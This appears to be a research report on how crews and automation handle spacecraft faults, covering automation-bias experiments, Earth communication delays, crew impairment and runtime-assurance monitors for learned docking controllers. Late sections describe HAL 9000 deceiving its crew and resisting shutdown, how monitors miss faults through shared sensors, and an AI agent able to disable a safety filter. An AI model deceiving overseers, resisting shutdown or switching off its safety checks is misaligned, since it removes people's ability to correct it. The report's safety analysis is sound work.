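Life support faults often leave people time to diagnose them. Researchers have used AutoCAMS, a simulated spacecraft life support system, to study how well people do this. Its automation controls oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity until something breaks, such as a valve that sticks open. A red light then comes on, and the participant has to find the cause and order the right repair. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which the participant controls the affected system by hand.

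*Automated fault-management in a simulated spaceflight micro-world* (Lorenz, Di Nocera and colleagues, 2002) compared three levels of help. At the low level, a computerised guide helped people search for the fault. At the medium level, an expert system suggested a diagnosis and a repair, using a model of the equipment instead of learning from data. At the high level, it also carried out the repair unless the person vetoed it. The help failed completely in 10 per cent of trials.

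When the automation worked, people identified faults faster and more accurately. When it failed, they slowed down more at the medium level of automation than at the high level, which the researchers had not expected. People at the high level had used some of the time the automation saved to check the system, so they understood the system's condition better.

Reporting a later experiment in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) gave a possible reason to doubt that result. The high-level version had always allowed a fixed time for a veto, so its users were under different time pressure. Practice also had strong effects.

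Manzey and colleagues trained 56 engineering students and divided them into four groups of 14. All of them first worked without help. Three groups then used an aid that correctly diagnosed 18 faults before it gave a wrong diagnosis. The researchers had told these groups that the aid could be wrong and that they should check it.

| Help | Average time to identify a fault | Time oxygen was out of range during faults | Wrong repair when the aid was wrong |
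|---|---|---|---|
| None | Slower than with an aid | Longer than with an aid | 1 of 14 |
| Diagnosis | 28.3 s | 142.5 s | 6 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and list of actions | 28.5 s | 137.6 s | 7 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and automatic repair after approval | 20.9 s | 103.1 s | 5 of 14 |

Of the 42 people with an aid, 18 (43 per cent) followed its wrong diagnosis. The differences between the three aids were not statistically significant. Of the 14 people without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly, so it was not especially hard to diagnose.

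Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. They spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, whereas people who caught the mistake slowed down. The researchers suspected that some had looked at the numbers without taking them in. A crew that follows a rule to check the aid may therefore still miss its mistakes.

The aids were still useful. Their users diagnosed nearly all the ordinary faults correctly, compared with 91 per cent for the group without help. If the aid is wrong on a share w of faults, and people respond as they did here, it reduces the total number of wrong repairs as long as

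0.43w < 0.09(1 − w) + 0.07w.

This holds if the aid is wrong on fewer than about one fault in five. The real threshold could be higher, because people who often saw the aid fail would probably check it more carefully. It could also be lower if the aid's mistakes were more dangerous than those people make on their own.

After the aids were removed, the groups that had made repairs themselves controlled oxygen better than at the start of the experiment. The group with automatic repair did slightly worse. Its members could still diagnose faults, but they had missed practice in controlling the system by hand, which a takeover requires.

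### Whether experience makes people more careful

Manzey and colleagues also report that 21 per cent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis from the aid in an earlier AutoCAMS experiment, by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey in 2008. People who had seen the aid fail during training checked it more thoroughly than those who had only heard that it could fail.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested this further in *Misuse of automation*, with 88 students and the aid that carried out repairs after approval. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. After 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, it gave everyone a wrong one. Nine of the 44 people who had not seen it fail before followed this wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had. The early failure mattered more than the number of correct diagnoses, which made no clear difference.

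The type of failure in training also matters. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, describes an experiment with 24 participants, some of whom experienced faults for which the alarm did not sound. These people later missed fewer faults, but they were no better at rejecting wrong diagnoses. Of all the participants, 75 per cent followed a wrong diagnosis. A crew that has practised with alarms that fail to sound may therefore still trust a false explanation.

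All the participants were novices, and astronauts train for much longer. But the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found that experts also trust automation too much, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. In Reichenbach and colleagues' study, however, seeing a failure cut the share of people misled from 20 to 5 per cent.

### Are slow faults caught more reliably?

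A slow fault gives people more time to respond only if they learn of it early. Suppose a scrubber fails when carbon dioxide in the 100 m³ cabin is at 3 mmHg, an alarm sounds at 6 mmHg, and the programme's emergency limit is 10 mmHg. The alarm sounds after about 4 hours, which leaves 5.5 hours to respond. An alarm triggered by a steady rise in carbon dioxide could sound sooner.

If 5.5 hours remain, the median response takes 30 minutes and the spread is 0.8, the earlier formula gives about a 0.1 per cent chance that a response would be too late. The main risk is then a wrong diagnosis, which the AutoCAMS results suggest could be hundreds of times more likely when an aid is wrong.

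A crew that orders the wrong repair may still have time to correct it. In the AutoCAMS experiments, a person counted as misled after the first wrong repair order, but in a real cabin the carbon dioxide would keep rising, showing that the repair had failed. If each attempt takes half an hour and the crew needs another hour to see whether it worked, they can make three full attempts before the limit. In a 10 m³ cabin they would have only 33 minutes after the alarm, enough for one attempt. Extra attempts help less if people keep trusting the same wrong diagnosis, so a crew with hours to spare should have a second person work out the cause without seeing the aid's answer.

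If the sensor has failed too, the fault may go unnoticed for longer. A headache is an unreliable warning because weightlessness can also cause one. In a study of station crews, 19 of 49 astronauts reported headaches. NASA therefore requires spacecraft to record and display the main air measurements continuously, which also lets people spot a slow trend before an alarm sounds.

Trends revealed a slow leak on the station in 2019, which grew worse in 2020. Finding the cracks was much harder than noticing the loss of air. Noise from nearby equipment interfered with the acoustic leak detectors, so the crew released small, light pieces of material and watched where the air carried them. They had time for this because the station was losing air slowly. In Orion, a crew would have to go straight to their spacesuits if a leak were large enough to trigger the station's emergency alarm.

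## When Earth is far away or the crew is impaired

The crew that searched for the space station's slow leak could get advice from the ground almost at once, but near Mars an answer could take 44 minutes. Distance lengthens the crew response time for any override that needs help from Earth. Lost sleep or a recent return from weightlessness can also lengthen response time. Some faults also slow the crew responding to them. When a scrubber fails, for example, the carbon dioxide that builds up may impair the crew repairing it. Beard (2020), in *Characterization of How CO2 Level May Impact Crew Performance*, concluded that such impairment could make emergencies harder to handle, although researchers have not established how large the effect is.

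### Old emergencies with a longer delay

For the 2023 paper *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions*, NASA researchers Parisi, Panontin and colleagues searched transcripts and records from Apollo and the space station for events in which the ground had to act or give directions quickly. They then worked out on paper, without simulator tests, how those events might have gone with the delays expected on future missions. For the lunar surface they used a round trip of 5 to 14 seconds, compared with about 3 on Apollo, because NASA's Deep Space Network now adds delays of its own. For Mars they used up to 40 minutes.

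Their fullest scenario starts with a real failure on the station in 2013. The pump in one of two cooling loops shut itself down because the fluid was too cold. The other loop could not cool everything, so critical equipment risked overheating. A flight controller restarted the pump, but after half an hour the loop was still too cold, and the team began to suspect a valve. Four shifts of controllers and engineers worked around the clock for 12 days, until astronauts replaced the pump module on a spacewalk.

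The researchers then moved the first two hours of this failure to a ship 20 light-minutes from Earth:

| Task | Station, 2013 | Crew of four on the way to Mars |
|---|---|---|
| Restart the pump | A flight controller | One astronaut, with a second checking each step |
| Decide what to switch off | Other flight controllers | The other two astronauts |
| Test the valve | Ground team, by remote command | Crew, by hand |
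| Search old test and manufacturing data | Engineers on Earth | Engineers on Earth |
| Planned work for the day | The crew carries on with it | Nobody is free to do it |

Controllers on Earth would learn of the shutdown after 20 minutes, and their first advice would reach the crew after 40. If the crew found at 30 minutes that the restart had not worked, they would get no reply to that news until at least the 70-minute mark. Controllers would not send commands to the valve themselves, because their data on the ship would be 20 minutes old.

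Much shorter delays can also matter. On Apollo 16, a controller watching by video noticed loose straps on one astronaut's tool harness and told the other to secure them before they snagged. Soon afterwards, ground controllers stopped the crew from doing something that would have brought more dust into the cabin. With a delay of 6 seconds each way, the second warning could have come too late.

Apollo 13 is a more serious example. After the explosion, controllers thought that a fuel cell had 18 minutes of power left. In that time, the crew had to start up the lunar module and save the navigation data, which normally took about 20 minutes. Controllers shortened the procedure as they read it out. In one brief stretch of the transcript, the astronauts make five requests or readbacks that need an answer. The signal delay for those answers totals 15 seconds at 3 seconds each, and 70 seconds at 14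 seconds each. The crew could save some of that time by asking several questions at once, but then a misunderstanding would go uncorrected for longer.

From such cases, Parisi and colleagues concluded that delays of seconds to a minute already weaken ground controllers' ability to guide a crew and catch fast-developing problems. They think controllers start to lose effective oversight at a round trip of 5 to 10 seconds. At one to five minutes, the crew has to make some urgent decisions alone, and at around 10 minutes, all of them. They call these thresholds notional, since nobody has flown a crewed mission with such delays.

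### Which faults Earth can still help with

McBrayer, Chai and Judd, in *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions*, calculated the delay along four possible routes. The longest was about 22 minutes each way, and while the crew was near Mars it ranged from about 15 to 21 minutes. If L is the one-way delay and G is the time controllers need to work out an answer, advice from Earth arrives in time only if

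time available > 2L + G + the time the crew needs to carry it out.

The table applies the longest delays to faults from earlier sections. It leaves out G, so it gives Earth more credit than it deserves:

| Fault | Time people have to respond | Left after one exchange from the Moon (14 s) | Left after one exchange from Mars (44 min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thruster sticks on, 20 m from a station | 28 s | 14 s | None |
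| Docking software fails to brake at 35 m | 60 s | 46 s | None |
| Punctured hull, as on Mir | 28 min | Almost all | None |
| Scrubber failure, 10 m³ cabin, after the alarm | 33 min | Almost all | None |
| Station-sized leak of 5 mmHg per minute | 67 min | Almost all | 23 min |
| Scrubber failure, 100 m³ cabin, after the alarm | 5.5 hours | Almost all | 4 h 46 min |

Earth can still help a crew at the Moon with everything except the fastest faults. It can help a crew at Mars with a large leak only if controllers know the answer almost immediately, because the station's rule reserves the last 10 of the 23 minutes such a leak allows for retreating.

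Even the slowest fault in the table allows only a few exchanges. Diagnosis usually takes several rounds, in which engineers propose a cause and someone tests it. If each round takes half an hour of work and the final repair takes another half-hour, a crew in Earth orbit could fit ten rounds into 5.5 hours. At the longest Mars delay, each round takes 74 minutes, so only four fit.

At times, Earth won't be able to help at all. McBrayer and colleagues found that every route included one period of two to three weeks when the Sun disrupted the radio link. On long stays, this happens while the crew is at Mars, so planners can avoid scheduling a landing or launch then. On short stays, it comes about two months after the crew leaves for home, and satellites at Mars can't relay the signal because the Sun disrupts their link too. A relay craft sharing Earth's orbit, well ahead of or behind the planet,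 would keep the link open but add about five minutes to the delay each way.

Crewmates may be out of reach as well. In NASA's reference plan, two astronauts land and two stay in orbit. If the landing site were in the northern hemisphere, the orbiting ship would have a direct view of it only about a third of the time, with gaps averaging nearly 17 hours. Unless satellites relayed their calls, the pair on the surface would often have to handle an emergency by themselves.

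### Experiments with delay

Few experiments on Earth have tested the communication delays that matter most here. Parisi, McTigue and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Delayed Communication on NASA's Human-Systems Operations*, found 22 suitable papers with 32 results. Only one result involved a delay in the lunar range: air traffic controllers rated work with drone pilots as less acceptable when speech took 5 seconds to arrive than when it took 1 second. Four papers covered problem-solving with a delay of 5 minutes each way, and none tested it at 22 minutes.

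In an earlier medical experiment, by contrast, experts guided untrained people through ultrasound scans, and delays of up to 5 seconds did not affect their ability to get good images. But a crew with 18 minutes of power left cannot wait for the next instruction the way a patient lying still can. The effect of a few seconds' delay probably depends on how many exchanges a task needs and whether the situation is changing.

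The experiment closest to real operations took place at NASA's Johnson Space Center in 2012. In *Autonomous Mission Operations*, Frank, Spirkovska and colleagues put four crews in a mock-up of a deep-space habitat, each led by an astronaut who had flown in space. Eight people with flight control experience supported them from a control room. The crews worked through a two-hour schedule with communication delays of 50 or 300 seconds each way. In some runs a water valve stuck open and later a power converter failed, and in others someone fell ill.

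Each crew first worked as the station's crews do now, with voice calls and procedures in static documents. They later repeated the same combinations of delay and scenario with text messages, procedures that showed the ground which step the crew was on, and software that diagnosed electrical faults and recommended a procedure. The software used an engineering model of the power system, and nothing in it was learned from data.

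To the researchers' surprise, the crews completed only about one task fewer with the longer delay, and the new tools made no clear difference. The delay had a clearer effect on workload. With the old methods, the crews' average workload rating rose from 3.25 at 50 seconds to 4.1 at 300 seconds, on a scale from 1 to 10 where anything above 3 is unsatisfactory. With the new tools, it stayed flat or fell slightly. Both crews and controllers found coordination harder with the longer delay and easier with the tools.

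Practice may account for some of the improvement, because the same crews always used the old methods first. The faults had no deadline of the kind falling cabin pressure would impose, so the experiment shows how hard people found the work but not how often they would have been too late. One crew member reported finishing the recommended procedure before the ground confirmed it, as a Mars crew would need to do.

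### How often a crew would need help

NASA tracks about 30 risks to people in space, and one is that a crew with less help from Earth will fail to deal with a critical malfunction. NASA used to call this the risk from inadequate "human-systems integration architecture", meaning the crew, machines, data and experts that together keep a vehicle working, but has since renamed it after "Earth-independent" operations. Buckland, Parisi and colleagues (2022) report in *NASA's Identified Risk of Adverse Outcomes Due to Inadequate Human-Systems Integration Architecture* that NASA rates the risk as red, or high, for lunar surface and Mars missions. For the Moon, their reasoning applies mainly to missions longer than 30 days. On shorter ones, they expect that people on the ground can contain most problems if the communication delay is small.

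The rating is based largely on how often crews have needed urgent help. On the station, serious faults that needed urgent diagnosis by mission control have occurred 1.7 times a year on average, and three or four times a year when the station was new. On 10 of the 11 crewed Apollo missions, the crew relied heavily on experts on the ground to deal with a significant fault. In *From Space to Street*, Vera (2025) counts 35 such incidents on Apollo, about three per mission.

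The counts depend on which events qualify. An earlier NASA analysis, which Beard cites, found about one event every two months in the station's first two years that could have led to the loss of the crew or the mission. It estimated that a third of these events were time-critical.

If serious faults strike independently at the station's average rate, the chance of at least one in t years is

P = 1 − e^(−1.7t).

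At the station's average rate, the chance of at least one fault is 13 per cent over 30 days, 57 per cent over a six-month trip to Mars and more than 99 per cent over a three-year mission. It is about 6 to 9 per cent over the two or three weeks when the Sun disrupts the radio link. A new ship would probably have more faults at first. At three or four a year, the chance over six months is 78 to 86 per cent.

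These are chances of needing urgent help, not of dying. The danger also depends on what share of these faults a crew could not resolve alone, which nobody knows. A three-year mission would have about five such faults at the station's rate. If crews failed to resolve one in 20, about 22 per cent of missions would have at least one unresolved fault. If they failed to resolve one in 200, about 2.5 per cent would. The station's record is little help in choosing between those figures, because its crew has more than 80 experts available during the day.

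### Tired, sleeping and suited crews

Before the 1997 Mir collision, the station's commander had asked to leave a sleep study because he was chronically short of sleep, but mission control refused. Lack of sleep was one of several handicaps that day, so it's impossible to tell from the accident how much it mattered.

In 2011 Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested the effect more directly in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss*. Participants ran AutoCAMS, the simulated life support system, once by day and once at night after more than 20 hours awake, with one of two diagnostic aids. The aids helped them keep up their performance when sleep-deprived, and the more automated one helped more. The tired participants were also less likely to trust the aid blindly. But they did worse on a secondary task, and their manual performance was more likely to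 suffer when they lost the aid. They seem to have protected the main task by giving less attention to everything else, which could be dangerous on a spacecraft if the next fault appears outside that task.

The faster a fault develops, the more it matters that the crew is asleep. Suppose the crew needs one minute to wake up, get out of their sleeping bags and reach a panel. In the Orion-sized cabin that would lose its safe pressure in 80 seconds, they would have 20 seconds left. After the carbon dioxide alarm in the 100 m³ cabin, the same minute would hardly matter. But sleeping people are less likely to notice an odd noise, a smell or a drifting number, so a fault that triggers no alarm could go unnoticed until they wake.

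A spacesuit gives Orion's crew days instead of minutes to deal with a leak, but its pressurised gloves make small switches and connectors harder to handle. A crew should therefore have controls it can work in gloves for anything it might need to do after suiting up. To limit fatigue, NASA gave the Artemis II astronauts and mission staff advice on sleep schedules.

### Flying after weightlessness

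The inner ear senses which way is down, and in orbit the brain learns to rely less on that signal. After landing, moving the head can create a false sensation of motion.

The Space Shuttle provides the longest record of people landing a spacecraft by hand after time in orbit. *Long-duration spaceflight adversely affects post-landing operator proficiency* (Moore, Dilda and colleagues, 2019) reports that touchdown was outside acceptable limits on 20 per cent of the first 100 missions. On six of those missions, the Shuttle touched down at or above its tyres' limit of 217 knots. The fastest landing, at 224 knots, came after the commander moved his head and became briefly disoriented. According to *Eye-Head Coordination in 31 Space Shuttle Astronauts during Visual Target Acquisition*, the Shuttle also had an automatic landing system, which NASA kept as an emergency backup.

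These flights lasted less than three weeks, and there was no comparison group of pilots who flew the same approaches without first going to orbit. Weather and ordinary pilot error presumably caused some of the bad landings.

Moore and colleagues designed a more controlled test for astronauts returning from about six months on the station. Eight men drove a simulated car in a moving cabin and did short tests of memory, reaction and coordination. They did this before the flight, on the day of their return (usually 20 to 22 hours after landing), and twice more in the following days.

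| Average result | Before flight | Day of return | Four days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the wrong lane, mountain road | 8.6% | 25.6% | 10.9% |
| Time to get back into lane | 1.4 s | 2.4 s | 1.1 s |
| Error when following a moving target | 41 pixels | 37 pixels | 37 pixels |
| The same, while also typing in codes | 48 pixels | 93 pixels | 43 pixels |
| Simple reaction time | 292 ms | 288 ms | 286 ms |
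| Cones hit on a slalom course | 3.3 | 3.6 | 2.6 |

The returning astronauts reacted as fast and followed a target as well as before, but their tracking error nearly doubled when they had to do a second task at the same time. They also had trouble with the long curves of the mountain road, though not with the quick turns around the cones. The researchers suggest that long curves depend more on the slow sense of tilt that weightlessness disturbs.

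Lack of sleep does not seem to explain this. Nine other people took some of the same tests after 30 hours awake. They felt about as sleepy as the astronauts, but neither their driving nor their tracking got significantly worse. The group was small and the tasks were short, so this does not show that sleep loss is harmless on a long watch.

A control group of twelve people who had not flown took the tests on a similar schedule. They spent 22 per cent of the mountain drive in the wrong lane before the long gap and 25 per cent after it. On their worst day, the astronauts kept to their lane about as well as the control group, although the control group drove about a third faster. The experiment shows that the astronauts lost much of their own skill, but not that they became unusually bad at the task.

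The astronauts took 71 per cent longer to get back into lane. Suppose the docking crew from earlier in the report, which has 60 seconds to respond and a median response time of 30, slowed by the same proportion. Its median would rise to 51 seconds, and the share of late responses would rise from 8 to about 38 per cent. A crew that only had to press an abort button might slow down much less, because the astronauts' simple reaction time did not change. The case for simple commands such as "abort" and "hold" is therefore even stronger for a crew that is landing or has just landed.

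Clément, Moudy and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of short-duration spaceflight on the execution of critical mission tasks*, tested ten private astronauts a few hours after missions of 4 to 21 days. The private astronauts had trouble standing up, walking and turning around obstacles, but less trouble than 36 astronauts who had been away for 6 to 12 months. On Mars, the same problem could slow an astronaut who has to reach a valve or leave a damaged lander.

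Valinia, Folta and colleagues (2023) point out in *Risk trade-space analysis for safe human expeditions to Mars* that ground support is weakest on arrival at Mars, when months of weightlessness have already weakened the crew. With a signal delay of about 19 minutes, a 13-minute descent like Apollo 11's would be over before anyone on Earth saw it begin.

Moore and colleagues recommend refresher training in a realistic simulator shortly before landing, displays that make tilt easier to judge, self-tests of fitness for duty, and fewer simultaneous tasks. Their experiment most directly supports reducing simultaneous tasks, but they did not test any of the four as a remedy.

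### Several alarms, and faults that take the override with them

When the station's cooling loop shut down in 2013, one fault set off about 30 alarms. At 10 seconds each, reading them would take a crew member 5 minutes before anyone chose a response. Vera notes that the station's response procedures are only "one failure deep". Flight controllers supply the judgement the procedures lack by looking for a common cause, checking for confirming cues, and asking how soon the fault will do harm and what the next worst failure would be. A Mars crew would have to make those judgements itself, possibly with half its members busy on a repair.

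Alarms are much more common than serious faults. The station has had about 29 alarms a year in the class that calls for immediate action to prevent injury or damage, or roughly 17 for every fault that needed urgent diagnosis. A crew that treated each alarm as an emergency would soon be exhausted.

A second, separate fault can also occur before the first is repaired. At the station's average rate, the chance of another serious fault during a 12-day repair like the one in 2013 is about 5 per cent. About five serious faults would be expected on a three-year mission, and if each took 12 days to fix, the chance of at least one overlap would be about one in four.

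The calculation assumes that faults are independent, which is least true when one fault disables the means of dealing with another. A cooling failure may force the crew to switch off the computer they need for the diagnosis. A loss of power can disable both a controller and its manual backup. On Nauka, the thrusters fired before the crew had a working link to stop them. If an override is broken 1 per cent of the time for unrelated reasons, and 5 per cent of the faults it is meant for also disable it, it will be unavailable for about 6 per cent of those faults. Making the override itself more reliable would then help little, so it needs its own power, wiring and cooling.

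### What NASA is preparing

According to Vera, NASA plans to automate as much of the first response on Mars missions as is safe. The crew would handle urgent problems that the automation can't solve, and Earth would handle everything that can wait. On the station, by contrast, ground controllers take over almost directly from the automatic responses. The plan suits the response times in the earlier table, but it depends on onboard tools that NASA is still developing.

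According to *Space Human Factors Research* (2025), NASA has spent seven years on seven related projects. One of them produced Daphne-AT, an assistant that helps astronauts detect, diagnose and fix life support faults. *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions* (Selva et al., 2022) describes tests of a first version in a university laboratory and in NASA's Human Exploration Research Analog, a habitat on Earth where crews carry out simulated missions. NASA also planned to use the habitat to test teamwork under the communication delays expected on lunar missions. During Artemis II, it sent researchers to Johnson Space Center to observe how people recorded anomalies and made decisions in real time.

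Valinia and colleagues estimate that a faster round trip, of less than 400 days, would cut the number of faults by a factor of two to three. It would also shorten the crew's time in weightlessness, but it would not solve the delay or the lack of spare parts.

In January 2026 NASA asked companies what they could offer for handling faults without help from Earth, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA seeks industry input on AI-driven anomaly response for Earth-independent crewed missions* (2026). The request covers engineering models and machine learning, including software that predicts how long a fault will take to do harm. A crew could use that prediction to tell whether it had time to wait for Earth, but if the software overestimated the time, the crew might wait when it should act. NASA is evaluating such tools partly on data from the station, including its carbon dioxide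 scrubbers.

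## Learned controllers and AI assistants aboard

Most of the tools NASA is considering for Mars would only advise a crew. A neural network can also steer a vehicle, and in 2025 two research teams tested learned software on a small robot that flies inside the International Space Station. Engineers can usually trace a conventional controller's command back to the rule that produced it. A network's commands come from thousands of numbers set during training, so engineers find it harder to predict which situations it will handle badly, and a person watching it may not recognise a mistake.

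### Scoring the chance of a timely intervention

Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, propose a scheme for judging the risks of an AI system before anything goes wrong. The chance that people will intervene in time depends on four factors. The two researchers try the scheme out on HAL 9000, the computer that runs the spaceship in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and kills most of its crew:

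| Factor | Scale | HAL 9000 |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before the AI's output affects what it controls | Order of magnitude, such as seconds, minutes or hours | Milliseconds |
| Observability of the system's inner state | 0 (complete black box) to 5 (easy to understand) | 1 |
| Human attention | Hours of monitoring a day, or time between checks | Weeks between checks |
| Correctability | 0 (impossible to correct) to 5 (trivial) | 0 |

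HAL scores 1 for observability because the crew can only talk to it, and it can deceive them. It scores 0 for correctability because it is a black box and very hard to switch off. In the film, an astronaut eventually disconnects it, but too late to save his crewmates. The scale does not measure how long a correction takes.

If the delay is very short and either observability or attention is poor, the scheme calls for an oversight component or a monitoring protocol, unless the effects are trivial. HAL meets these conditions. A second rule calls for a backup without AI when people can neither correct a system nor take it offline. Williams and Yampolskiy would also have made HAL easier to shut down, but they are not sure that this or regular monitoring would have saved the crew, because HAL had unrestricted control of the whole ship.

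The weak point is the delay. The scheme defines it separately for each thing an AI controls, but HAL gets a single figure because it can command every part of the ship instantly. That sits badly with the researchers' own remark that navigation takes a long time and that crews plan manoeuvres well in advance. The delay also ends when a command takes effect, which can be long before it does irreversible harm. Three wrong commands, with times from earlier sections, show the difference:

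| Wrong command | Takes effect | Time until harm or a safety limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fire a thruster towards a station 20 m away | At once | 41 seconds |
| Open a vent that lowers the station's pressure by 5 mmHg per minute | At once | 67 minutes |
| Switch off the carbon dioxide scrubber, with four people in 100 m³ | At once | About 10 hours |

If people watch all three systems equally badly, the rule treats them alike, even though an alarm and a crew member may be enough for the scrubber. The scheme can also be too optimistic, because it doesn't subtract the time the override itself needs. An order of magnitude is too coarse for the fast cases. The illustrative docking crew acts too late 55 per cent of the time when it has 28 seconds and 8 per cent of the time when it has 60, but both count as "seconds".

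Attention has to be judged against the time to harm. An hourly check would catch a failed scrubber in the 100 m³ cabin with hours to spare, while a weekly check would usually come after the crew was ill. The scheme is a reasonable way to find the systems that need closer analysis, but that analysis has to use actual times.

### Learned control on the Astrobee robot

Astrobee is a cube about 30 cm wide that flies around the station's cabin using electric fans. It works out its position by comparing its camera images with a map of the station. NASA keeps three aboard and lets researchers load their own software.

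A Stanford-led team went first, on 13 February 2025, with a network that never controlled the robot directly. Banerjee, Cauligi and Pavone (2025), in *Deep Learning Warm Starts for Trajectory Optimization on the International Space Station*, trained it on about 13,000 example paths that a conventional solver had computed. During the test the network proposed a path, and the same solver then corrected it step by step until it met the limits on speed, force and distance from obstacles. A good first guess saves the solver time:

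| Task | Solver alone | Solver with the network's guess |
|---|---|---|
| Straight movement | 8.3 s | 8.9 s |
| Rotation | 2.6 s | 1.1 s |
| Obstacles like those in training | 14.3 s | 7.0 s |
| Unfamiliar obstacles | 11.2 s | 12.7 s |

With unfamiliar obstacles, the network mostly produced paths that broke the solver's limits, such as paths straight through the obstacle. The solver had to repair them, so a bad path caused a delay of about a second and a half instead of a collision. The obstacles were virtual in any case. Operators on the ground stood by to fly the robot remotely, and the software could abort if the robot lost track of its position. Astronauts spent 35 minutes setting up and packing away, and the robot worked for about four hours without them.

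This arrangement contains the network's mistakes well, but the solver can enforce only the limits someone has given it. It also depends on an accurate estimate of the robot's position, which drifted in parts of the cabin with few visual landmarks even when the planned path was good. Banerjee and colleagues describe the final paths as the same with and without the network. However, the paths' average costs differed by almost a third for familiar obstacles, in the network's favour, so the first guess may influence the result more than they suggest.

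The US Naval Research Laboratory gave its network more authority. On 27 May 2025, in an experiment called APIARY, the network replaced the part of Astrobee's software that decides how hard to push and turn (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025). It had learned by reinforcement, which means trial and error with a numerical reward. *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment* (Stewart, Chapin and colleagues, 2025) describes how 10,000 simulated robots practised in parallel, earning points for getting close to a target position and angle and losing them for moving fast. The exercises grew harder over 22 levels, with more varied targets and later with changes in the robot's mass. The resulting network came within 10 cm and 20 degrees of its target in about 92 per cent of simulated trials, compared with less than 10 per cent for a network trained without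 the gradual increase in difficulty.

In space the team had about seven minutes, enough for eight manoeuvres. The robot undocked, turned both ways and moved half a metre, but its first attempt to dock again failed. When the position error exceeded a set limit, the onboard error detection switched automatically to NASA's standard controller, which held the robot still. A human operator then started a second attempt. The robot docked while the signal was lost, so for part of that manoeuvre people on the ground could not have stopped it, and the onboard check was the main protection left.

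Software made the fast decision to stop, leaving a person to make the slower decision to try again. The two halves of the safety system may not have been fully independent, because the standard controller uses the same position estimate as the network did. Chapin and colleagues suspect, but could not confirm, that the station's own movement caused an error in that estimate. The standard controller held the robot steady this time, but a backup that shares a faulty sensor can repeat the error it is supposed to correct.

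One failure in eight tries is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 50 per cent. It also fits the simulations, since a network that misses 8 per cent of its targets has a roughly even chance of missing at least once in eight tries. A miss by a 9 kg fan-driven robot is a nuisance, but if a capsule's docking software failed that often, and each failure led towards a collision, the illustrative crew would need about three minutes to respond, instead of 96 seconds, to keep the risk at one collision in 100,000 dockings.

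The learned controller was also less accurate than the standard one. The laboratory argues for it mainly because engineers could train a network for a new task in minutes to hours and prepare it for variations that are hard to cover by hand. Chapin and colleagues accept that engineers can't yet give the kind of mathematical proof for reinforcement learning that they can for classical control.

### Monitors for faults too fast for people

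One answer to that problem is to prove something about a simpler program that watches the network. Engineers call this runtime assurance, and ATV's independent monitor did a similar job for conventional software. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) describes it in layers:

| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| Plan A, the main controller | Flies the approach, and may be a neural network |
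| Plan B, the safety filter | Checks commands as they come and changes or replaces unsafe ones |
| Plan C, the backup controller | Steers to a path on which the spacecraft can coast safely |
| Plan D, a safe mode | Points the solar panels at the Sun and the antenna at Earth to avoid losing the spacecraft |

In Plan C, the spacecraft coasts along an ellipse relative to the station without using its thrusters. Once it is on that path, people have time to diagnose a fault that would otherwise do harm in seconds.

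A filter can replace a command completely or change it only as much as safety requires. A simple one for the capsule in the first docking example would compare the distance to the station, d, with the distance the capsule needs to stop. At closing speed v and braking rate a, with a safety margin b, it would let the approach continue only while

d > v² / 2a + b.

The capsule approaches at 0.5 metres per second and can brake at 0.025 metres per second squared, so it needs 5 metres to stop. With a 2-metre margin, the filter starts braking at 7 metres, 56 seconds after the software should have. The crew has those 56 seconds to act first. If nobody does, the filter brakes 4 seconds before the last moment when the capsule could still stop in time. If a thruster sticks on when the capsule is 1 metre from the station, a person has only 4 seconds in all to respond, while a filter running ten times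 a second gets about 40 chances.

The filter doesn't depend on how the main controller computes its command. *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection* (2023) uses an aggressive conventional controller, which gives way to a backup that flies to a safe ellipse. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) applies a filter to a network trained to copy example docking flights. The filter kept the spacecraft out of the forbidden zone around the target. Without it, even a well-trained network entered the zone, because its detours ran along the edge. An AI research agent developing the controller could turn the filter on or off with a single setting. This is reasonable in a study of which designs work, but on a crewed vehicle the controller and the tools that update it should have no access to that setting.

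Such methods no longer need unusual computers. *Safety-Guaranteed Imitation Learning from Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) demonstrates a learned controller for flying close to another spacecraft. The controller has safety guarantees and runs in real time on commercial hardware.

### What a monitor cannot catch

A guarantee of this kind covers only the dangers and assumptions engineers put into the model, as the review *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (2026) points out. Suppose the capsule's range sensor reads 3 metres too high. The filter then starts braking at 4 metres instead of 7, and the capsule hits the station at about 0.22 metres per second. If the sensor is right but the thrusters deliver only half their normal braking, the capsule hits at about 0.27 metres per second. A filter that checks only distance and speed would also allow an approach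 to the wrong port, or one that sprayed exhaust over a solar panel.

The biggest risk in pairing a learned controller with a monitor is that they share sensors. If the controller makes a dangerous mistake once in 100 dockings and the monitor independently misses one mistake in 1,000, the pair fails once in 100,000 dockings. But if 5 per cent of the controller's mistakes come from bad sensor data that also makes the monitor miss them, the pair fails about once in 2,000. Giving the monitor a separate sensor would lower that rate, but improving its code would hardly change it.

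The backup controller also needs a safe trajectory to follow. Near a station, that can be an ellipse along which the spacecraft coasts, but a lander 35 metres above the Moon would fall if it coasted. Its monitor would have to start an abort within a second or two, using an engine that the fault had not affected. A backup controller also needs enough working thrusters, which Starliner lacked for part of its 2024 approach.

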